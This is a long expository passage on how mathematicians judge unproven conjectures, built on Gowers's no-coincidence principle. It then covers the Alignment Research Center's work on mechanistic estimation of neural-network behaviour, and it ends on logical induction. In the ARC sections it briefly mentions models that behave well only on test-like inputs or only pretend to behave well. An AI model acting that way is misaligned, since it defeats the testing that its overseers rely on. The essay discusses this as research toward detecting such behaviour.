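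He shows that this can work for a fixed mathematical statement too. One example adds 1,000,000 to the five-digit number that starts at the 201st digit of 2<sup>1200</sup>. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, and this recipe doesn't seem to make primes more or less likely, so 7% is a reasonable credence that the result is prime. The digits turned out to be 06441, and 1,006,441 is prime. The 7% was still sensible, because it described the whole class of numbers that similar recipes produce. Using the *last* five digits of 2<sup>1200</sup> would put the result in a different class, because it would have to be even.

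A famous conjecture doesn't come with an obvious class. Gowers proposes that when mathematicians call a conjecture *S* probably true, they are really judging whether a certain kind of argument exists. Their reasoning often has two steps:

1. *S* could be false only if a miracle occurred, and a miracle needs an explanation.
2. Explanations that could do this job are rare, so there probably isn't one.

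The first step rests on his no-coincidence principle that when "an apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, it happens for a reason. He also states a more general no-miracle principle, which covers surprises that have no natural probability. For example, if P = NP, being able to check a factorisation quickly by multiplying would be enough to guarantee a quick way to find the factors. That would be astonishing, but it doesn't seem right to call it a coincidence.

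A reason in this sense need not be a proof. The Alignment Research Center describes it as something that would make a listener say, "Oh, I get it". One of its examples is a pattern that Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1, although we might expect the lead to keep switching between the two groups. Up to 100, there are 13 primes in the first group and 11 in the second. The informal explanation is that primes and their powers, counted together, split evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often.

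Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, think most well-studied regularities of this kind have an adequate informal explanation, even though mathematics is full of conjectures that people believe but can't prove. If they are right, this record of explanations is the main evidence for the no-coincidence principle.

### The normality of π

When Gowers wrote in 2023, mathematicians could not even rule out that from some point on every digit of π is 0 or 1.

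Suppose that 3 made up 11% of the digits of π. In a random sequence of digits, the share of 3s tends to 10% with probability 1, so this would be an outrageous coincidence and would need a reason. Most of the reasons we can imagine would affect the early digits. If 3 made up 11% of the digits from the start, the first million would contain about 110,000 3s. A million random digits would typically contain within a few hundred of 100,000, and the first million digits of π contain 100,229.

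A reason for a late bias is harder to imagine, partly because decimal expansions depend on the number ten, which has nothing to do with circles. Nobody knows an argument for a late bias in any number built simply from familiar irrational numbers, and √2, *e* and π² show no pattern. Gowers adds that, on average, the greater a coincidence is, the easier it is to explain. If π had only finitely many 7s, somebody would probably have found out why.

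He traces this last idea to the number theorist Don Zagier, who argued that many problems in number theory are hard because they require a proof that things happen exactly as we would expect. Such facts may have no special explanation. So the failure to prove that π is normal is hardly evidence against it, because we would expect a proof to be hard to find even if π is normal.

The principle doesn't apply to every unlikely event. The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. Random digits would have had a one in a million chance of matching them, but nobody asks why they are there, whereas the equally unlikely 000000 would have been a shock. Gowers roughly defines a miracle as an event that is very unlikely given what we expected and very simple to describe. He considers the run of six 9s within the first thousand digits of π, where random digits would have only about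 a 1% chance of containing six equal digits in a row. He finds this surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation.

### Why *e*<sup>π√163</sup> is almost a whole number

This kind of reasoning can fail. The number *e*<sup>π√163</sup> has twelve 9s after the decimal point, so it lies within 10<sup>−12</sup> of a whole number. To someone who has never calculated it and doesn't know the relevant number theory, it looks like any other expression made from *e*, π and square roots, such as π√2 or *e*<sup>π²</sup>. The fractional parts of such numbers are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance of one being that close to a whole number would seem to be about two in a trillion.

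Gowers thinks the low credence was perfectly reasonable, though mistaken. A few members of the class are close to whole numbers for a reason, and this person couldn't tell that *e*<sup>π√163</sup> was one of them. Another is (1 + √2)<sup>30</sup>. Adding (1 − √2)<sup>30</sup>, which is only about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, cancels the square roots and leaves a whole number.

Suppose that one expression in a million is this close to a whole number for a reason. Before calculating *e*<sup>π√163</sup>, it is right to bet heavily against its being one of them. Once the calculation shows how close it is, the closeness is about 500,000 times as likely to have a reason as to be luck.

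The reason is that the function whose coefficients McKay compared with the dimensions of the Monster equals exactly −640,320³ at one special point. Its series there shows that *e*<sup>π√163</sup> falls short of 640,320³ + 744 by about 196,884/*e*<sup>π√163</sup>, or 7.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. The function's value is a whole number because, in the number system built from √−163, every number factors into primes in essentially one way. This property is rare, and 163 is the largest number for which it holds.

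Someone who knows about this property will compare *e*<sup>π√163</sup> with the values for other numbers that have it, such as 43 and 67. To five places, *e*<sup>π√43</sup> is 884,736,743.99978, and to seven places, *e*<sup>π√67</sup> is 147,197,952,743.9999987. We should therefore expect *e*<sup>π√163</sup> to be close to an integer too. Gowers points out that even a person who had heard only that 163 was special, without knowing whether this mattered, should have become less confident that *e*<sup>π√163</sup> was ordinary.

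### Goodman's riddle and natural statements

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why it is reasonable to extend some patterns and not others. In Gowers's version of Goodman's example, "grue" means green until the start of 2050 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue in 2050.

Gowers finds the same puzzle in Ramsey numbers. Join every pair of *n* points with a red or a blue line. The Ramsey number *R*(*k*, *k*) is the smallest *n* for which there must be *k* points joined only by red lines or *k* joined only by blue ones. For example, *R*(3, 3) = 6. Classical results place *R*(*k*, *k*) between (√2)<sup>*k*</sup> and 4<sup>*k*</sup>, and Gowers thinks almost all specialists expect it to grow roughly like *C*<sup>*k*</sup> for some constant *C*. He then invented a rival:

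*D*(*k*) = (2 + cos(π log₂ *k*)/10)<sup>*k*</sup>.

This equals 2.1<sup>*k*</sup> when *k* is an even power of 2, and 1.9<sup>*k*</sup> when *k* is an odd power of 2. Suppose we learned that *R*(*k*, *k*) was about 2.1<sup>*k*</sup> at *k* = 2<sup>20</sup>. Both formulas would fit, but they differ enormously at 2<sup>21</sup>, and hardly any mathematician would bet on *D*.

He answers that *D* is unnatural, and he explains naturalness by how "rigid" a description is. A description is rigid if it relies on constants unconnected with the problem. The 10 and the cosine in *D* have nothing to do with coloured lines. But a constant may only seem arbitrary. In a group, if *x*² is the identity for every element *x*, then *ab* = *ba* for all elements *a* and *b*. The 2 disappears if we restate the condition as "every element is its own inverse". The condition that *x*<sup>5</sup> is the identity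 has no similar translation, and the corresponding statement is false.

He adds the principle that a sequence that arises naturally in mathematics usually has a nice formula, or at least a nice approximate formula if no exact one exists. The simplest functions that stay between √2 and 4 are constants, so he expects the *k*-th root of *R*(*k*, *k*) to approach a constant. He knows of exceptions to the principle but thinks they are rare.

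Which formula counts as nice depends on what we know. Suppose *n* points on a circle are all joined by lines, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside. With one to five points, the circle has 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. If we know only these values, the obvious guess is that the number doubles each time. Counting the places where lines meet rules this out, because it shows that there are never more than *n*<sup>4</sup> regions, and repeated doubling would pass that limit at 18 points. The nicest remaining formula is the one polynomial of degree four that fits the five values. It correctly gives 31 regions for six points and 57 for seven.

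Gowers calculates how much these checks should raise his confidence. Before them, he puts the chance that there is a nice exact formula at 75%, in which case it is almost certainly this polynomial. If there isn't one, he puts the chance of getting 31 anyway at one in six. Seeing 31 then raises his confidence to 18/19, or about 95%, and seeing 57 raises it to roughly 99.5%. Two successes raise it this much because the bound had already ruled out the main alternative.

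We can reject some Goodman-like statements without a theory of naturalness. One example is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes except the powers of 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup>, which are not. All the checked cases of Goldbach's conjecture fit this claim too, but it would take no miracle for the claim to be false, because it fails if the primes continue to follow their usual pattern.

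Gowers admits that he has no definition of "miracle" or "nice formula" that would satisfy a determined follower of Goodman. A term that oscillates with log₂ *k* would be quite natural in an algorithm that keeps halving its input, so mathematicians have to judge *D* against this particular problem. They may also misjudge a constant, as the example of 163 shows. Naturalness seems to be a better guide to the general form of an answer than to its details. Gowers suggested √2 and 4 as the most natural values for *C*, but in 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe ruled out 4 by proving an upper bound with a slightly smaller number in its place.

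### Does the account only move the probability?

A conjecture can be false in two ways, so

P(*S* is false) = P(false for a reason) + P(false by pure chance).

The no-miracle principle makes the second term negligible. Estimating the first term requires the probability that a reason exists, but a reason either exists or it doesn't. Gowers concedes that he has so far replaced one puzzling probability with another. He answers that we can treat the miracle as one of a class of similar miracles and ask what proportion of them have explanations.

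This is some progress, because mathematicians have spent their careers looking for explanations and have a feeling for how often each kind turns up, whereas they can't observe Goldbach's conjecture being true in 97% of cases. But someone still has to choose the class. We could compare a bias in π with biases in other familiar irrational numbers, where nobody has found one, or with the several number-theoretic patterns that first break at enormous values. MacFie's method of grading credences in batches has the same difficulty. Gowers accepts that people who know different things will choose different classes, and the example of *e*<sup>π√163</sup> is a reason to think they should. He doesn't give a rule for two people who know the same things and choose differently.

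### Truths that may hold for no reason

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has long argued that some mathematical facts are "true for no reason" (Chaitin 2001, *Paradoxes of Randomness*). His main example is a number he calls Omega, the probability that a program made of random bits eventually stops. Omega has a definite value, but no program can compute all its binary digits, and any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list can settle only finitely many of them.

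In *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a 2006 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen replies that Chaitin confuses having no proof in a particular system with having no proof at all. Every digit of Omega is provable in *some* system. Chaitin has also suggested that a fact is true for no reason if no simpler axioms imply it. Raatikainen objects that many beautifully simple theorems would then be true for no reason. Another contributor to the discussion suggests that the reason for each digit is which programs stop and which don't.

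Gowers could give a shorter answer, because his principle applies only to miracles. Each binary digit of Omega is 0 or 1, and neither would be surprising. A block of *k* digits has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values, and Christiano and colleagues would expect even an ideal estimator to give the right one a probability of only about 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. But one of the values has to be right, so the block is no more a miracle than the digits 626433 in π. Omega would count against the principle only if its digits had a striking pattern that nothing explained.

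John Conway looked for simpler examples in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013). He studied a rule that turns 2*k* into 3*k*, 4*k* + 1 into 3*k* + 1, and 4*k* − 1 into 3*k* − 1. Starting from 8, the rule gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. If large numbers are equally likely to be even or odd, each step is equally likely to multiply the number by about 3/2 or about 3/4, which amounts to growth of about 6% a step. After 200,000 steps the number should have about 5,100 digits, and in Conway's computation it had passed 10<sup>5000</sup>. He called it "probvious", short for probabilistically obvious, that the sequence never returns to 8.

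In the random model, each step multiplies 1/*n* by 2/3 or 4/3. These average to 1, so the chance that *n* ever falls by a factor of *F* is at most 1/*F*. A number above 10<sup>5000</sup> therefore has less than one chance in 10<sup>4999</sup> of getting back to 8. Conway worried about one path that fell by a factor of about 76,000 where he expected it to grow. But he had plotted six paths for 20,000 steps in each direction, so one fall that large is not very surprising.

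Conway believed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that the sequence avoids 8. There is a tiny chance that it returns to 8 by luck, so he saw no reason to expect a proof that it doesn't. This argument seems too quick, because the random model of the primes also gives a tiny chance that some large odd number is not a sum of three primes, and mathematicians have proved that no such number exists. In any case, his example supports Gowers. A return to 8 would be a miracle with no apparent explanation, and the growth rate is a good informal reason to expect that it won't happen, although there is no proof.

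*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (DeDeo, 2024) raises a more serious objection. Suppose some thousand-digit even number were not a sum of two primes. We could prove this by going through every smaller prime, but the proof would have more than 10<sup>990</sup> steps, and nobody would call it a good reason. DeDeo therefore takes the no-coincidence principle to imply that outrageous coincidences have reasonably short proofs. But under a standard assumption in complexity theory, somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, a vast number of logical truths have no short proofs. So either good reasons don't always lead to short proofs, or the principle is a useful rule of thumb that is false in general.

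The first option looks better. Take a random 3-SAT problem with 100 variables and 1,000 conditions. A given choice of true-or-false values meets every condition with probability (7/8)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−58</sup>, and there are about 10<sup>30</sup> choices, so almost certainly none of them works. This two-line argument is a good reason to believe the problem has no solution, yet the proofs that known methods produce for individual problems become exponentially long as the problems grow with the same ratio of conditions to variables. DeDeo objects that if a statement can have a good reason without having a short proof, the principle is a poor guide to what to try to prove next. That seems right, but the principle could still be a good guide to what to believe.

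DeDeo also suspects that the principle's success may be partly self-fulfilling. Mathematicians who trust it will avoid statements that would be true only by coincidence, so they will rarely find an exception. Christiano and colleagues doubt that their evidence is biased in this way, because an observed regularity that nobody could explain would be famous. Their reply applies to patterns that people have noticed, but not to those that nobody looks for. The record therefore supports the principle mainly for the natural statements that mathematicians study, and Gowers limits his claim to these.

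Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for an exception is the consistency of strong axiom systems. No derivation from the axioms of set theory, however long, seems to end in a contradiction, and it isn't clear what would explain this. Saying that the axioms are true of sets assumes at least as much as it explains. Christiano and colleagues leave the case undecided until someone defines "explanation" precisely. The Alignment Research Center has since proposed a formal version of the principle for circuits. Gowers offers no justification for his own version and finds it mysterious that surprising patterns in mathematics so often have explanations.

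### Asking what could make a conjecture fail

Someone who follows Gowers asks what could make the conjecture fail and which of those possibilities the evidence has already excluded, rather than counting confirmations. Another trillion digits of π would exclude almost nothing new, so they should barely change anyone's confidence. New theory can change confidence without any new cases. For example, all five counts of regions in the circle agreed with doubling, but one short argument about growth was enough to reject it.

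The method depends on which reasons the person using it can think of. Someone who doesn't know number theory can't think of a reason for *e*<sup>π√163</sup> to be nearly whole, but that is weak evidence that none exists. It is stronger evidence when an expert who knows many of the ways such patterns arise can't think of a reason. Even experts can miss a reason that comes from another field. In 2026 an AI model refuted a well-known conjecture in discrete geometry using what OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes as unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory, which also explains why *e*<sup>π√163</sup> is nearly whole.

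## Heuristic estimates of what a program or neural network does

Gowers relies on mathematicians to judge whether a surprising pattern has a reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, wants an algorithm that uses such reasons to predict what a program will do. The algorithm would read the program and an explanation of its structure, then return an estimate, such as how often the program outputs 1. People would not need to understand the explanation, which could be as long as the program. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the eventual aim is to estimate how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe, even if catastrophes are too rare to show up in tests.

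### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu start from a rule they call the presumption of independence, which is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then revise the estimate. For example, suppose each input to an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, is 1 half the time. With no other information, we estimate that the gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If someone notices that both inputs come from the same wire, the estimate rises to a half. If one of those inputs also passes through a NOT gate first, the estimate falls to zero. A heuristic argument chains together many estimates like this. Unlike a proof, it can be undermined by a further true observation even if it contains no mistake.

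*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies the rule to prime factors. Each number up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If we presume that both scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated, we start with an estimate of 0. If we then factorise 100 of the numbers and find that 58 score +1, someone who treats them as a random sample will estimate the average as 16/100, or 0.16. But someone who presumes independence has learned only about those 100 numbers, so they move the estimate to 16/2<sup>30</sup>, about 0.000000015.

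The tiny estimate is much better here. The scores up to a billion add up to −25,216, so they average about −0.000025. A billion coin flips, each scored +1 or −1, would typically add up to about 32,000, positive or negative.

ARC doesn't expect every such argument to succeed. It claims that when one fails, there is a better argument that explains the failure. In this form the claim is almost impossible to refute, because when a critic points to an unexplained pattern, a defender can always reply that the explanation hasn't been found yet.

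### A no-coincidence conjecture for circuits

The Alignment Research Center has therefore proposed a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output and so shuffle the possible strings of bits. For a reversible circuit that reads and writes 3*n* bits, the surprising property is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

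A random shuffle would almost never have this property. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs that end in *n* zeros, because the other 2*n* bits can be anything. Each has a 2<sup>−*n*</sup> chance of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros, so we would expect about 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them to do so. If we treat them as independent, the chance that none does is

(1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2*n*</sup></sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>.

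For *n* = 10, about a million inputs each have a one in 1,024 chance, and the probability that they all miss is about 10<sup>−445</sup>.

Some circuits do have the property, though. The simplest one flips every bit, so any input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. We can see the reason in its structure, which is just 3*n* NOT gates side by side. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that someone could write down briefly. More exactly, there is a fast checking algorithm that reads a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does. (Here "fast" and "reasonably short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit.)

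The checker is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* without any visible pattern. Then only 2<sup>*n*</sup> different inputs matter, and each has a 2<sup>−*n*</sup> chance of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/*e*, or 37%. The checker has to accept all the circuits of this kind that have the property. If they have no other structure that the advice could describe, it will also accept the 63% that lack the property. So the advice is evidence for the property but doesn't prove it.

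Because of this tolerance, the conjecture is weaker than the claim that NP = coNP. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can quickly check a short certificate for every "yes" answer, and in coNP if it can do so for every "no" answer. Deciding whether a circuit has the property is in coNP, since a single input that breaks the property certifies a "no". It is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Given an ordinary circuit with one output, one can build a reversible circuit that flips its own last *n* bits unless the ordinary circuit outputs 1. The new circuit has the property exactly when the ordinary one never outputs 1, and deciding that is known to be as hard as any problem in coNP.

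ARC only asks the checker to reject most randomly chosen circuits. If it had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The weaker requirement also helps with DeDeo's objection that many truths have no short proofs, because a short reason that isn't a proof would be enough.

ARC's first formal statement of the conjecture failed. It used circuits with a single output bit, and the supposedly surprising property was that the output is always 1. But many natural kinds of deep random circuit compute a constant, so the property isn't surprising. A checker could also run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without any explanation. ARC allows that a similar trick might trivialise the current version. It also suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms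 can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A refutation might lead ARC to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable.

### Sampling and mechanistic estimates

The usual way to estimate a program's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. A mechanistic estimate is instead derived from the program's structure. The Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference with a network that reads *n* bits. A simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0, but 100 runs on different inputs all return 1. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for all the others.

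This would be strange advice for a person. A hundred 1s in a row would be very unlikely if the average were really 0, so there is almost certainly a reason for them. ARC agrees, and it thinks an estimator should return 1 once it has an explanation. ARC objects to sampling because we infer that a reason exists without learning what it is, so we can't tell when it will stop applying. For example, a model might behave well only on inputs that look like tests. Baker once held that checked cases give no support to a claim about all numbers. ARC's rule for estimators is similar, but it is a design choice and doesn't imply that the runs are worthless as evidence.

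Mechanistic estimates can be especially useful for rare events. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we understand the model well enough to see that the conditions are independent, we can multiply the probabilities and get 10<sup>−18</sup>. We would need about 10<sup>18</sup> random runs to estimate this probability directly, but only about three million to measure the three conditions separately.

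Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the same unusual inputs met all three, the true probability would be 10<sup>−6</sup>, a trillion times higher than the product. In ARC's example, knowledge of the structure justifies the multiplication. A real estimator that had missed a relation between the conditions would give the same reassuringly low estimate.

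The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its overview describes mechanistic estimation as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, for each neuron as well as for the whole model. The estimator may still run the program, and may even choose at random which inputs to examine.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation, can always do at least as well as sampling. Under this conjecture, each type of network would have an estimator whose inputs are the network's parameters, an explanation not much longer than the parameters, and a tolerance ε. The estimator would take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error would be no larger than that of averaging 1/ε² random runs. For a program that outputs 0 and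 1 about equally often, averaging 10,000 runs gives a typical error of 0.005, so the estimator would have to be about that accurate in the same time.

The original statement had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center closed it by giving the network an extra input, the context, and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. The same explanation must then help answer a question for each context, and it is far too short to list all the answers.

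To see why the principle might be true, consider a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. It takes about 10,000 random runs to notice the difference. If the cause is that several gates share inputs, the explanation can identify them and the estimator can correct for the effect. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no deeper reason for the number 502, but the explanation can specify that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations. These two examples are a good reason to take the principle seriously, but they don't show that every discrepancy is of one of these kinds.

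An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so a stronger version of the principle requires an algorithm that follows the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, using a similar amount of compute. ARC's reason for following the training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, no efficient algorithm could extract an explanation from the finished parameters alone, but one that followed the training could have recorded the structure as it formed.

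The estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. ARC accepts this because the principle would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. The guarantee would not cover an explanation that came with someone else's model and was not built by watching that model's training.

### Cumulant propagation in random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by weights, and then applies an activation function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks with random weights. Their method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network.

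The method, cumulant propagation, tracks numbers called cumulants that summarise how the neurons' outputs vary. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. The steps are:

1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. All their other cumulants are 0.
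2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of each neuron's weighted sum. This step has an exact formula.
3. Approximate the activation function by polynomials, and use them to calculate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs up to some chosen order *K*. Ignore the higher ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the means at the end.

A small example shows how including more cumulants improves the estimate. Let *x* and *y* be independent standard Gaussian inputs, and let two neurons compute ReLU(0.6*x* + 0.8*y*) and ReLU(*x*). Each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A third neuron applies ReLU to the difference between these outputs, and its true mean is 0.178. If we assume that the two outputs are uncorrelated and their difference is Gaussian, we estimate 0.329. But both outputs depend on *x*, so they have a covariance of 0.180, and including this lowers the estimate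 to 0.227. The third-order cumulant of the difference is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth-order one lowers the estimate to 0.206. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so the sums are closer to Gaussian and ignoring high-order cumulants causes less error.

The estimate's accuracy depends on what it ignores. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance doesn't, so Wu and colleagues had to calculate more carefully whenever the same neuron appeared more than once in a cumulant. Without this and a related correction, the error stopped shrinking with width.

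They proved that for a fixed number of layers of width *n*, the best version of their method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² to reach an error of ε, when ε is small enough, while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to others. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of arithmetic operations with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised it for real hardware.

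The advantage over random sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a test of whether a number exceeded 3, and estimated how often the number passed. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs of the network, they had a typical error under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. In that many random runs, such an event would usually never occur, so sampling would give an estimate of zero.

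ARC wants to fix the weakness on deeper networks. With AIcrowd, a platform for programming competitions, it set up a $100,000 contest on random networks of width 256, with eight hidden layers in the example configuration. Entrants had until 19 September 2026 and could use any method, including sampling.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar results on other random problems. One is to estimate what fraction of all directions lie on the positive side of every one of *k* random planes through the origin. If these *k* conditions were independent, the fraction would be 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, but for two planes whose positive directions are 60 degrees apart, it is 1/3 rather than 1/4. ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time and simplifies its description of the remaining region after each step, keeping the information most likely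 to matter later. It roughly matches or beats sampling on this problem and on counting the solutions of random 3-SAT problems. It falls behind sampling on the permanent (the determinant's formula without the minus signs) of random matrices of 0s and 1s.

These results show that the presumption of independence can be accurate and efficient when there is no hidden structure. They give little evidence about whether hidden structure always has a short explanation, because none of these estimators needed an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The "inductive step" would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

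### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first serious attempt to handle trained networks dealt with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and training sets only the second. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because training could choose weights that make high-order cumulants large. ARC instead proposed an explanation that lists the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the network. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate widths.

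When training sets all the weights, even tiny networks are hard to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, describes networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. One with 10 parameters takes two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its output is linear within each of a few regions of possible inputs, so the researchers could check the regions one by one and calculate an error rate very close to the measured one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

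ARC also has a stricter test of understanding, called surprise accounting. It counts the bits of luck an explanation still relies on, where a check that could equally well have gone either way counts as one bit. The explanation of the 10-parameter network relies on about 40 bits. That is plausibly no more than the number of bits training used to select the parameters, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

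A 32-parameter network that reads three numbers is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used its approximate symmetries to estimate this accuracy roughly as well as sampling does. They then put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several neurons do, including one that stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time. But they couldn't turn what they had learned into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competed with sampling. Hilton (2026) still called this goal "surprisingly difficult" for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August.

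### Objections and odds

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical that its plan could succeed. He finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though not absurd, and notes that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without anyone creating a formal language for them. But he worries more about facts that a network learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the text it learned from did so, and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to take some such facts as given. If it could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it would be useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

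He also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

ARC responded in 2026 by separating facts about computation from facts about data. It now aims to explain everything that follows from the code and parameters, and to take as given only facts about where the inputs come from. For example, ARC wants to derive how much less often a chess program beats a particular opponent after losing its queen, because that is a fact about computation. Among facts about the data, it prefers simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves well", which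 is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC has also stopped trying to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. It wants one explanation, about as large as the model, that helps with typical questions, with the estimator using computing time to handle unstructured details.

This is a reasonable answer to the question of where to draw the line, but it makes the task more ambitious, and ARC has not yet tested it on a model trained on real data. It works in theory in the simplest case, where the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. We can estimate the centre from the data and then calculate the program's average output mechanistically. The text that a language model learns from can't be described so simply.

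Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which for a neural network means training it. The 432-parameter network is some evidence against this second claim, because people failed to explain it even with far more effort than training it would take. The evidence is indirect, since they analysed the network largely by hand and Christiano is betting on an automated search. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. Matolcsi's figure was much lower than the 10–20% he remembered colleagues giving. Christiano also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12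 months.

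## Logical induction and prices set by betting

The Alignment Research Center wants estimates that follow from a program's structure. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked how credences should improve as a slow prover settles more statements. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the theory behind AI safety.

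"Logical Induction" treats a credence as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and anyone may buy from the reasoner or sell to it at that price. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, and the prices are good if no fast trading program can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. This standard is weaker than the older requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner, which only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet.

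### Traders and exploitation

The prover keeps a finite list of established statements and can add to it each day. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The list could also come from a growing library of machine-checked proofs, like Lean's Mathlib.

A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell shares. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write down the strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in prices can't cause a sudden jump in what the trader buys or sells.

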